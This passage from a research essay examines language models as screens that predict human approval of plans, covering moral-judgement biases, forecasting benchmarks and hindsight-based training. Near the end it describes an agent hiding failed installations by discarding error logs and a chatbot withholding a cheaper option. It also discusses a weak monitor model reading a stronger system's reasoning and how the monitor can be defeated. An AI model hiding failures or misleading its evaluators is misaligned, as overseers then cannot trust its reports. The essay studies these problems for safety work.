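A model that predicts the overall verdict of a population well may still be wrong about the people a plan harms. In the pesticide example, those are the families with wells at the edge of the city, who may be a small part of the population. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group in one of their datasets. But they noted that, even within the United States, most models fail to capture the opinions of people over 65 and of very religious people. They thought that models could not represent cultures absent from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

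Changing the language of the prompt can also change a model's verdict, though not necessarily towards the views of that language's speakers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. All the models tested deviated from human preferences, sometimes very strongly, and the same model's preferences varied with the language. A screen for a bilingual city might therefore give different verdicts on the same outcome depending on the language its designers chose for the prompt.

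Dilemmas of this kind are an unreliable way to measure anybody's values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up, because the presentation of the options had influenced the results. Rating one scenario at a time, as in Strimling and colleagues' study, avoids that particular problem.

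A model that misjudges a group at random will cause both misses and false rejections. A bias towards the typical opinion is more dangerous. The families with wells may be furious while everyone else is content, and a model with this bias will predict that the families are content too. A screen that checks each group separately would then miss their objection, though whether a minority's objection should stop a plan is a separate question.

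### Biases towards inaction and towards "no"

Some errors have a consistent direction, so we can work out how they would affect the screen. Researchers have documented two especially well. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in four studies, which Dolan (2025) summarises in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first study, 285 Americans from a representative sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices or allow medically assisted suicide, and to 9 problems that pit self-interest against the good of a group.

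In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people: they preferred doing nothing much more often, even when acting would help more people. For example, when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend leaving the law unchanged. They preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so a dislike of breaking rules doesn't explain the bias.

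In the second study, the researchers recruited 474 new participants and reworded the dilemmas so that either "yes" or "no" could stand for the same action. The models tended to answer "no" whichever action it stood for, so rewording a question could reverse their recommendation. People's recommendations stayed fairly stable. The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheung and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that GPT-4o didn't tend to answer "no", so it may be a partial exception.

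Omission bias would cause false rejections in most approval screens, because plans usually propose doing something. The city's plan to release sterile mosquitoes is likely to be wrongly rejected, because the intervention is unfamiliar and the alternative is to do nothing. But the same bias would cause misses when the plan is to do nothing. For example, a screening model that favours inaction might approve a proposal that the city stop testing the wells to save money.

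The tendency to say "no" also causes false rejections if the prompt is "Would residents endorse this plan?" If the prompt is "Would residents regret it?", the same tendency causes misses, because "no" then means that the plan can go ahead. If the bias lowers every plan's score by the same amount, designers can correct it by lowering the threshold. This doesn't work for omission bias, which raises the scores of some plans and lowers those of others.

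These studies mostly measured what a model recommends, whereas a screen requires the model to predict what other people would think. A model could favor inaction too much and still correctly predict that people don't share that preference. The early version of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* used two kinds of prompt, one asking for advice and one asking the model to emulate a research participant. Emulating one participant is closer to what a screen requires, but it still differs from estimating what share of people would approve.

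The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version had strong biases of both kinds. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on the results of psychology experiments. This fits the earlier worry that raters' preferences pull a model's answers away from its best estimate. It also suggests using a model like Centaur for screening, if the result holds beyond one family of models from 2024.

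### Which plans the other biases favour

Models also differ from people in what they object to. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with average human ratings published in 2015. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care and loyalty. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap on loyalty.

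A screen with this bias might reject a plan that restricts watering gardens for a month, because it overestimates how much people mind the loss of liberty. It might also accept a plan to drain the pond in an old cemetery, because it underestimates how many people would find this disrespectful. Some of the gap between the models and the ratings may not be error, though, because the ratings are from 2015 and people's views may have changed since.

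The models in Cheung and colleagues' first study were also more altruistic than people when the good of a group required a sacrifice, such as saving water in a drought or helping a competitor. A screening model that expects the same altruism from residents will overestimate their approval of plans that require them to make sacrifices. It would then miss plans that sound virtuous but harm residents more than they think the cause justifies.

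Wu and Dreher found a related error in how models explained the doctor's behaviour. People thought that a doctor who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty than one who stayed silent, but no greater wish to help others. They were also more likely to suspect the reporting doctor of hostility towards the colleague. All five models attributed reporting to a wish to help, and they were less likely than people to suspect hostility. In four of the five, suspected hostility was also less closely related to judgments of the doctor's character than it was in people. The models still agreed with people that reporting was better than silence, so the error would not necessarily change a verdict. It could cause a miss if a plan's success depended on people trusting whoever carried it out. For example, residents might regard a campaign to name neighbours with stagnant ponds as spiteful, while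 a model attributed it only to public spirit.

Exaggeration is another common error. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. In Wu and Dreher's data, reporting the fraud raised people's ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points, but it raised the ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b by 2.21 to 2.61. Llama-3.1-8B understated the effect, with an increase of 0.62. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) found that models' choices about whom a car should save broadly matched people's preferences but followed them more rigidly.

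Exaggeration doesn't change the verdict on a plainly good or bad outcome, since a predicted approval of 1 percent leads to the same verdict as 5 percent. For a mixed outcome, the effect depends on what the description emphasises. If news of the contaminated wells lowers approval by 30 points and the model predicts a drop of 50, the screen may reject a plan that people would have accepted. If the halving of disease raises approval by 20 points and the model predicts a rise of 40, the screen may accept a plan that people would have condemned. The models in Grizzard's study also rated neutral actions as better than people did. This error is likely to cause misses, because neutral outcomes are nearest to the threshold.

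### Outcomes that nobody has rated

Most of the outcomes in these studies are familiar, and text about similar ones is common. To test models on less familiar ones, Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in each of 30 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues' study, so that the text looked almost the same but meant something different. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

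| Original and altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him / to *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair *cross* / *into* a busy intersection | 3.32 / 1.76 | 3.76 / 3.60 |

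The models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini by only 0.42. Centaur and the Llama model it was built on changed theirs by a little over one point, but often for different scenarios than people did.

This error is serious for a screen, because "the residue stayed out of the wells" and "the residue stayed in the wells" look almost the same. The screen could pass a harmful outcome that resembles a well-known good one, as happened with the release of rightfully convicted prisoners, or reject a harmless outcome that resembles a notorious one.

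Still, the drop probably overstates the problem for current models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which reacted least to the changes, were far from the best models available in 2025, and Schröder and colleagues note that confusing opposites has become less common as models have grown. Even a good predictor would show some of the drop. People's average ratings ranged from −3.49 to 3.40 on the original scenarios but only from −1.87 to 3.01 on the altered ones, and errors of the same size lower a correlation more when the range is narrower. The human ratings may also be partly unreliable, since the people who approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection may have misread the sentence.

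GPT-4's success with unpublished survey experiments is evidence on the other side, but the two results are compatible. American survey experiments often resemble one another, so what GPT-4 had read about older ones would have helped it with the new ones. A plan from an advanced AI system might have consequences unlike anything people have written about, and researchers have rarely tested models on such cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios.

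Models may agree with people for different reasons, which would make their agreement on familiar cases less reassuring. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) had people and models judge 500 moral questions and give their reasons. Models from several families often agreed with the majority of people, but they weighed considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises differently from people, even when the verdict was the same. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer. If they are, its verdicts could differ from people's in a new situation where, for example, preventing harm requires breaking a promise.

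### Opinions before and after the event

The screen has to predict what people will think after living with a plan's results, but the people in these experiments only read a few sentences about strangers and gave a rating. Someone who reads that a city's wells are contaminated may react quite differently from someone who has been drinking the water. Accurate predictions of readers' ratings therefore don't establish that a model can predict the judgments of people who have lived with the results.

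Two studies give indirect evidence about whether models capture how people's judgments change over time. Wu and Dreher had data from two groups of people. One group read about the insurance fraud as a recent event in their own team, and the other read that they had heard about it some time after it happened. On the six-point scale, the second group gave the doctor about a third of a point less credit for acting out of duty. The five models changed their ratings by less than a tenth of a point between the two versions. The groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, so the lapse of time may not have caused the difference between people. Xie and colleagues' comparison, which Wu and Dreher cite, gives similar evidence, because the models in it were poor at reproducing how survey answers change over the years.

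A proper test would ask residents for their opinion of a project before it starts and again several years later, and have a model predict both answers. For the second prediction, the model would get a full account of the results. If the model's predictions were closer together than the residents' answers, it would be underestimating how much people change their minds. Used as a filter, it would let through plans that people come to regret, such as the pesticide plan, and reject plans that they come to like, such as the sterile mosquitoes.

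## Whether the model foresees costs that the plan does not state

The people and models in those experiments rated outcomes that somebody had already described, but a screening model gets only a plan and has to work out the outcomes itself. If it misses a harm, it can't take that harm into account, however well it predicts people's judgements. For example, it can predict that residents would condemn the loss of their wells only if it first works out that a pesticide in the storm drains could reach the wells, which the plan's description never mentions.

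### How foresight limits the screen

Suppose a screening model checks many plans like the pesticide plan, each of which would do one serious hidden harm. The model mentions the harm for 40 percent of the plans, and the screen rejects 98 percent of those. When the model doesn't mention the harm, the plan looks like a cheap way to prevent disease, and the screen accepts it. The screen therefore catches 0.40 × 0.98, or about 39 percent, of the plans and misses about 61 percent.

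| How often the model brings up the harm | How often the screen then rejects the plan | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 61% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 22% |

The miss rate is 1 − f × r, where f is the share of harms that the model mentions and r is the share of plans with those harms that the screen then rejects. In this example, r is already close to 1, so perfect moral judgement would lower the miss rate by less than one percentage point, while doubling f would cut it by almost two thirds. A developer should therefore work on f.

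The figures are invented, and they assume that the screen accepts every plan whose harm the model overlooks. In practice, the model might reject some of those plans anyway, perhaps because it tends to predict disapproval of pesticide plans in general. If it rejected one in ten, the miss rate would fall to about 55 percent, but the same tendency would make it reject some harmless pesticide plans.

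A foresight rate of 40 percent can also mean two different things. The model may have a 40 percent chance of mentioning the wells each time it reads the plan. If designers then ask it five times and the attempts are independent, the probability that it mentions the wells at least once is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent. Or the model may always identify the harm in 40 plans out of 100 and never in the other 60, in which case asking again would not help.

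Besides mentioning the wells, the model has to give contamination a realistic probability. In the earlier example, the plan passed when the model put the chance at only 2 percent.

### What keeps a harm out of sight

The harm to the wells takes twelve years to appear. People probably write most about a project when it starts and when the first results come in, so a model's training data will contain more about the third summer of a spraying programme than about the thirteenth. Asking the model what the plan will have done after one year, five years and twenty years can partly make up for this.

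Other harms are easy to miss because they are spread thinly over many people. Suppose the city instead makes each of its 300,000 households inspect its gutters and file a report, which takes 20 minutes a year. Each household loses little time, but together they lose 100,000 hours a year. Small health risks add up in the same way. If a chemical raises everyone's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000, it kills about ten people a year in a city of a million. A model that predicts only how one average resident would react will find hardly any disapproval in either case. To detect the total harm, it has to multiply the small loss or risk by the number of households or people affected.

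Some harms depend on technical facts. For example, whether a pesticide threatens nearby wells depends on how tightly it binds to soil and how sandy the ground is. A model that knows both can work out the danger even if the plan doesn't mention water. But if nobody has measured how the chemical moves through soil, the model can't make up for the missing measurement by reasoning.

A plan that is harmless by itself can also cause harm in combination with something else. The residue might stay under the treated ditches until a dry year, when the city pumps much more water and draws the residue into the wells. The extra pumping might be part of another plan that the screen accepted the week before. The screening model needs to know what else is going on in the city to predict this kind of harm.

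In other cases, the description omits the fact that would reveal the harm. A chemist who reads that the pesticide persists in soil can ask where the residue goes. But if the plan mentions only "an approved treatment" that the city will apply every spring, the chemist has too little information to predict the harm. Designers can reduce this problem by sending a plan back until it includes the product, the dose and the place.

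These causes often overlap, as in the pesticide plan. Evaluators should still record which ones apply to each test plan, because a model that consistently adds up small losses may still fail to predict effects on soil.

### A drug described only by its formula

A model may also find nothing to object to in a plan that is described completely. *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, a LessWrong post, proposes having a simpler language model read everything the models inside a more capable AI system write, including their intermediate work. The whole system would stop if the text seemed to lead towards something harmful. A commenter imagined asking a superintelligent model for a drug to cure a disease and receiving only the drug's formula, a few characters long. The commenter asked how an older model could tell from the formula whether the drug would have disastrous side effects years later.

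The post's author replied that the example violated the post's assumption that a model can't do anything superintelligent in a single pass (the computation that produces the next small piece of text). The commenter answered that the example was meant to show why the assumption was bad, but the author wasn't persuaded.

An approval screen has the same difficulty whether or not the drug's designer is superintelligent. A screening model with flawless moral judgement would predict that nobody approves of a drug that slowly destroys the liver, but it would have no reason to think that this drug does so. A chemist can recognise some dangerous groups of atoms in a formula, but can discover many of a drug's effects on the body only by testing it.

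The screen would let through poisons if it accepted every unfamiliar formula, and block every new drug if it rejected them all. The best a screening model can do is report that it can't predict the formula's effects and recommend tests. Drug regulators similarly ask for results from animals and then from people, and some side effects still appear only after a drug is on sale.

The post's checker has one advantage over the independent reviewer that Seth Herd proposed, because it reads the designer's reasoning as well as the finished plan. If the designer noted in its reasoning that the drug builds up in the liver, the checker could notice it, but a reviewer that sees only the plan would miss it. One compromise would be to give the reviewer the data and documents that the proposing model used, without its arguments for the plan.

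### Simulating the consequences

A model may be able to foresee a harm but not mention it unless prompted to look for harms. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that makes a model write out the consequences first. They used it to improve a chatbot's advice, not to accept or reject plans, but a filter for harmful plans could use the same method.

The main model first answers a user's request. The same model or another one then lists events that could follow if somebody acted on the answer, events that could follow from those, and so on. It rates the likelihood and severity of each event as low, medium or high, and estimates whether the event would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if the model rates every event at the current depth as unlikely.

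The program then ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few. For each event, a model lists the affected groups, such as small business owners or rural communities, and describes how the event would affect them and what would worry them. The main model reads all this and rewrites its answer.

For the pesticide plan, the chain would need four steps, from the spraying to residue in the soil, to rain that carries it down, to groundwater, and then to the wells. If the model includes the right next event 80 percent of the time at each step, and there is no other route to the wells, it completes the chain about 41 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the chain about 81 percent of the time. Fairly small gaps in a model's knowledge of causes can therefore produce the low foresight in the first row of the table above.

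A wider search takes more computation. With five events after each event, four levels contain 780 events. The stopping rule reduces the computation, but if the model rates every event on the second level as unlikely, the rule could end the search before it reaches an event involving the groundwater. Finding unlikely but severe events is especially important for a screen.

The step that names affected groups could help the model foresee harms to a minority, because a model prompted to list who would suffer from contaminated groundwater should readily identify the families with wells.

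To test whether the method finds harms that aren't obvious, Sun and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100 prompts on topics such as education, workplaces and relationships. The prompts contain no openly harmful requests, but acting on the answers could do damage. A language model then drafted possible long-term consequences for each prompt. Human annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a harm recognisable by common sense, and assigned the final labels.

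The simulation improved the classification of these prompts by more than 20 percent over the other methods. Those included chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which it produces several answers and a program picks the best. The gain is encouraging, especially since step-by-step reasoning also lets a model consider consequences.

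But the dataset favours harms that models can foresee, because a harm could enter it only if a language model or an annotator thought of it, and the annotators started from the model's draft. The dataset is unlikely to contain a danger like the one in the groundwater in 1970, which experts at the time would have dismissed. The score also measures only overall accuracy. If most of the 100 prompts are harmful, as the dataset's purpose suggests, a method could score higher just by rejecting more plans, including many harmless ones.

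Sun and colleagues also compared the rewritten answers with those of other methods on three older safety benchmarks, using 100 randomly chosen prompts from each. The strongest of the other methods overall was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss an answer. GPT-4o-mini simulated the consequences in both versions of the experiment. The main model was Vicuna, an open model, in one version and GPT-4o-mini in the other.

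| Benchmark | Vicuna: wins and losses against debate | GPT-4o-mini: wins and losses against debate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% and 2% | 99% and 0% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% and 14% | 61% and 18% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% and 25% | 50% and 39% |

These wins are weaker evidence about hidden harms than the results on the 100 prompts, because AdvBench consists of harmful instructions. One user in the paper's case studies, for example, asks how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and it saw each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever answer came first. It may still have preferred answers that discuss consequences at length, whether or not those consequences were realistic, and it had no record of what would really have happened.

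In the robbery case, the simulation described the harm to young people, police and neighbours well. The rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider but still recommended that the cousin wait for the shortest possible time. A correct forecast does not prevent harm if the model helps with the plan anyway.

Of the errors the researchers found in the simulated chains of events, 71.6 percent were causal and only 1.4 percent were factual. This suggests that models have more trouble with cause and effect, which the pesticide plan depends on, than with isolated facts. The breakdown doesn't show how often a chain goes wrong.

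### Forecasts of named events and policies

Once a model has thought of the wells, it still has to estimate the chance that the pesticide reaches them. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how well models estimate the chances of real events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the outcomes can't be in the training data, because the events haven't happened when the models answer.

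The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.081.

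The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

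Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally forecast and update better in teams. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A prediction market lets people bet on an event, so the price is itself a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price they received.

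The objection matters more for a screen than for the leaderboard, because a screening model would have no market price to copy. Nobody runs a market on whether this city's pesticide will reach these wells. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in May 2026, AI on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, was approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecast but was still far behind the professionals.

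According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Skill at predicting next month's interest rate is weak evidence of skill at predicting what a chemical will do in twelve years.

Forecasting what an intervention will change is closer to the task of screening plans. Economists often publish a plan for an experiment, called a pre-registration, before they run it. Vivalt (2026) gave six models such plans and asked them to predict the effects, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She used only studies whose results came out after a model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web.

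The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra was clearly more accurate, but the simple guess also did well because most effects were small.

The models also gave a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The ranges therefore give some indication of how uncertain a forecast is, and a designer could send plans with very wide ranges to a human expert or a small trial.

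Few of the interventions in Vivalt's study made things worse, and a few badly predicted papers accounted for much of the average squared error. Forecasts that are accurate overall may therefore still fail on the harmful plans a screen needs to catch. Forecasts tended to be better for longer pre-registrations. This fits the idea that harms are harder to foresee when a plan leaves things out, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

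*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) looked at policies whose effects surprise people. It tested four models, using five different prompts, on 40 published findings, including an experiment in which daycare centres started fining parents who came late and lateness increased. The models were right 79.6 percent of the time, and 69.3 percent when they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. They were right only 39 percent of the time on the daycare fines, even though the study is famous and their training data probably covered it.

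On those three-way questions, telling the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points for findings people would expect, but by only 13.8 points for surprising ones. He concludes that models struggle to overcome a first intuition. The evidence for this is mixed, because average accuracy on these questions was about the same for expected and surprising findings. Three human annotators also agreed only moderately on which findings were surprising, and the best model, GPT-5.2, correctly answered 94.5 percent of the three-way questions about surprising findings.

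One of the prompts included a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. This lowered accuracy from 70 to 41.6 percent on surprising findings with three possible answers. A plan's description could have a similar effect without any attempt to deceive, for example if it included a statement that experts expect no impact on water.

These studies also suggest that asking a model the same question repeatedly does little to improve its accuracy. In Vivalt's study, forecasts from identical requests had an average correlation of about 0.97. He asked every question ten times, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the surprising three-way questions only from 69 to 71.9 percent. Much of the error therefore recurs across runs. A majority vote would also miss hidden harms that appear in only four runs out of ten. A screen should investigate every serious harm that appears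 in any run.

In all these tests, someone else chose the question. ForecastBench's questions are about particular events, Vivalt's are about outcomes that researchers planned to measure, and those in the study by He name the quantity that might rise or fall. A model screening a plan would have to come up with its own questions, such as whether a pesticide will reach the wells. The results are good evidence that a current model can give a reasonable probability once it has the right question, but much weaker evidence that it will think of the question.

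### Testing foresight on past plans

Evaluators could test both abilities on real plans. The LessWrong commenter who wanted to train models on council minutes and later polls described the kind of records they would need. They would take proposals as councils first published them, then use audits, inquiries, polls and repeals to find out what happened over the next several years. The test would miss harms that people never discover, because those leave no such record.

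The model would first read a proposal and list its likely consequences without hints. Graders who know the outcome, but not which model wrote the list, would check whether it includes the harm that later appeared. Next, the evaluator would name the harm and ask the model how likely it is. Last, the model would read a description of the actual outcome and predict how many residents approved. If it fails only the first task, it can judge the danger once someone names it but doesn't think of it unprompted. The test also needs many plans that turned out well, because otherwise a model that always predicts disaster would score well.

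It can be hard to establish what a plan caused. Illness may rise after a spraying programme for reasons unrelated to the pesticide. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) handles a similar problem in a test about policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system. For each policy, a statistical model estimates from earlier data how much activity there would have been without the change. Activity more than 20 percent above or below the estimate counts as an increase or a decrease. Language models and twelve people who know the system then answer the same 40 questions from the same material.

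A council test could use both the estimate of what would have happened anyway and the human comparison, but it would need far more cases. The 40 questions concern only five policies, and someone who always answered "increase" would get 16 questions (40 percent) right. The last period the questions cover ends on day 90, when the pesticide plan would still look like a success.

Famous mistakes are poor tests of foresight because today's models have been trained on accounts of how they turned out. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and the exhaust poisoned people for decades. In 1935, Australia released cane toads to eat the beetles in its sugar cane, and the toads became a pest that poisons native animals. Both harms came late and were poorly understood at the start, but a model can now reject either plan by recalling the outcome rather than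 predicting it.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much such memories can inflate a score. They assume that a memory moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way from its value without the memory to the true outcome. This removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give the toads a 5 percent chance of becoming a pest. Its squared error would be 0.95², or about 0.90. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth would raise it to 52.5 percent and lower the squared error to about 0.23, a reduction of three quarters.

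If the model would have assigned the actual outcome a 95 percent probability without remembering it, memory can remove almost no error. Under this assumption, memory helps most with outcomes that surprised people and that many people then wrote about. Famous regretted plans generally fit this description, so they will exaggerate a model's foresight more than almost any other cases.

Leaving out names doesn't reliably stop a model from drawing on what it has read about a case. Sun and colleagues tried this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and lowered their emissions during them. The prompt described the software but gave no date or company. The model's first answer explained how to build it. After the simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry, the model rewrote its answer to advise against building it. The first answer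 suggests that the model didn't immediately recognise the case, but it may still have drawn on what it had read about the scandal during the simulation. The prompt also describes cheating on a legal test, which makes the harm easier to foresee.

Telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date doesn't work either. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found that models' knowledge of later events leaked into tasks such as predicting election winners from candidates' biographies. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what people could have known before January 2023. They then compared the models' forecasts of events probably covered in their training data with forecasts of events that happened after training. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in accuracy. It worked worst for politics, perhaps because so many people write about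 elections. The models' written reasoning usually mentioned nothing after the cutoff date, so an evaluator can't reliably detect the leak by reading it.

Another approach is to test a model whose training text predates the plans' outcomes. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, before leaded petrol was sold and before cane toads were introduced to Australia. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult. The Decoder reports that Talkie, a similar model whose training text ends in 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936, though it also predicted that a second world war was unlikely. TypewriterLM is also much weaker than current models. It answers only 43.3 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for a small modern model,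 so if it failed to foresee lead poisoning, that would tell us very little about whether GPT-6 Astra can foresee such costs.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) instead proposes training a modern model to reason only from evidence available before a given date. But general knowledge from later years can also reveal the answer. Training data about the pesticide DBCP in California's groundwater shows that pesticides can get through soil, and that alone would make a model appear to have foresight about a spraying plan from 1970. Its training data would not give it similar help with a danger that scientists haven't discovered yet.

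A better test would use obscure plans whose results became public only after the model's training ended. The plans can be old. For example, a small town might have started spraying pesticide in 2014 and found the residue in its wells last month. Evaluators would still have to look for early signs, such as complaints in a local paper, because a model that remembers part of the outcome can avoid most of the error it would otherwise make. They would also need many plans. If a model foresaw the harm in 40 of 100 unrelated plans, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. The cleanest method is to record a model's predictions about plans that are starting now and wait for the results, which would take twelve years for the pesticide plan.

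## Where approval after the fact fails as a test of harm

To see which harmful plans people would approve of even afterwards, suppose the screening model never makes a mistake. It predicts everything a plan will do and exactly what share of people will endorse the plan after living with the results.

### The case for asking people afterwards

Approval given after the outcome is known is usually a much better guide to harm than approval given before. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise shoppers. The value of such advice depends on how well the purchase suits the shopper. But raters usually judge an answer before anyone acts on it, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising false hopes.

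In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the new television has the 8K resolution the shopper needed. A person or another model rates the advice only after seeing this result. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating, as long as the simulating model never reads the conversation. An approval screen could borrow this precaution by forecasting a plan's results from its actions and leaving out the benefits its description promises.

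To measure actual benefit, the researchers gave each shopper one feature the product had to have. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature scored −1. Anyone who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. When Llama-2-7B, a small open model, learned from immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while benefit fell to −0.71. When it learned with simulated results instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but benefit was 0.18. The forecasts didn't have to be especially good, since benefit was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the results itself.

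Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to return the product. These choices determined the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
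| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot was much worse than the other, but the difference showed up only in the later ratings. This is a good reason for a screen to predict retroactive approval.

Shopping is an easy case, though. The buyers learned within minutes whether the product met their one requirement, the information was correct, and the purchase affected nobody else. With the pesticide plan, how reliable people's approval is depends heavily on how many years of results they have seen. Liang and colleagues prove that if each year counts for a fraction γ as much as the year before, results after year N can make up at most γ^(N+1) of the possible range of a plan's total value. With γ = 0.9, someone who judges the plan in year 3 could be missing 66 percent of that range,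 compared with 25 percent in year 12 and 4 percent in year 30.

The researchers also prove that, with enough hindsight, people's preferences come arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen everything. The proof assumes that people judge what they see by how much it really benefits them, apart from some random error, so it doesn't cover someone who sees the illness but blames the wrong cause.

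People may also trust simulated results too much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI system. People followed 62.0 percent of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the advice, and 70.9 percent when they also saw the predicted financial result of each choice. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and overall accuracy hardly changed. Still, if a city official reviews a screen's forecasts, it would be wise to label them as forecasts and show how uncertain they are.

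### Harms that nobody traces to the plan

One failure that Liang and colleagues report involved a shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with RLHS mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, so they had nothing to complain about, despite paying an extra $180. In this version of the training, evaluators learned only about the product the shopper had bought. If they had seen the details of every product, they could have marked the chatbot down.

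Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general problem of judging from incomplete information. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and a person rates its work by reading a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator then can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program, and rates the work by averaging over what might have happened:

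perceived value = Σ P(what happened | what the evaluator sees) × value of what happened

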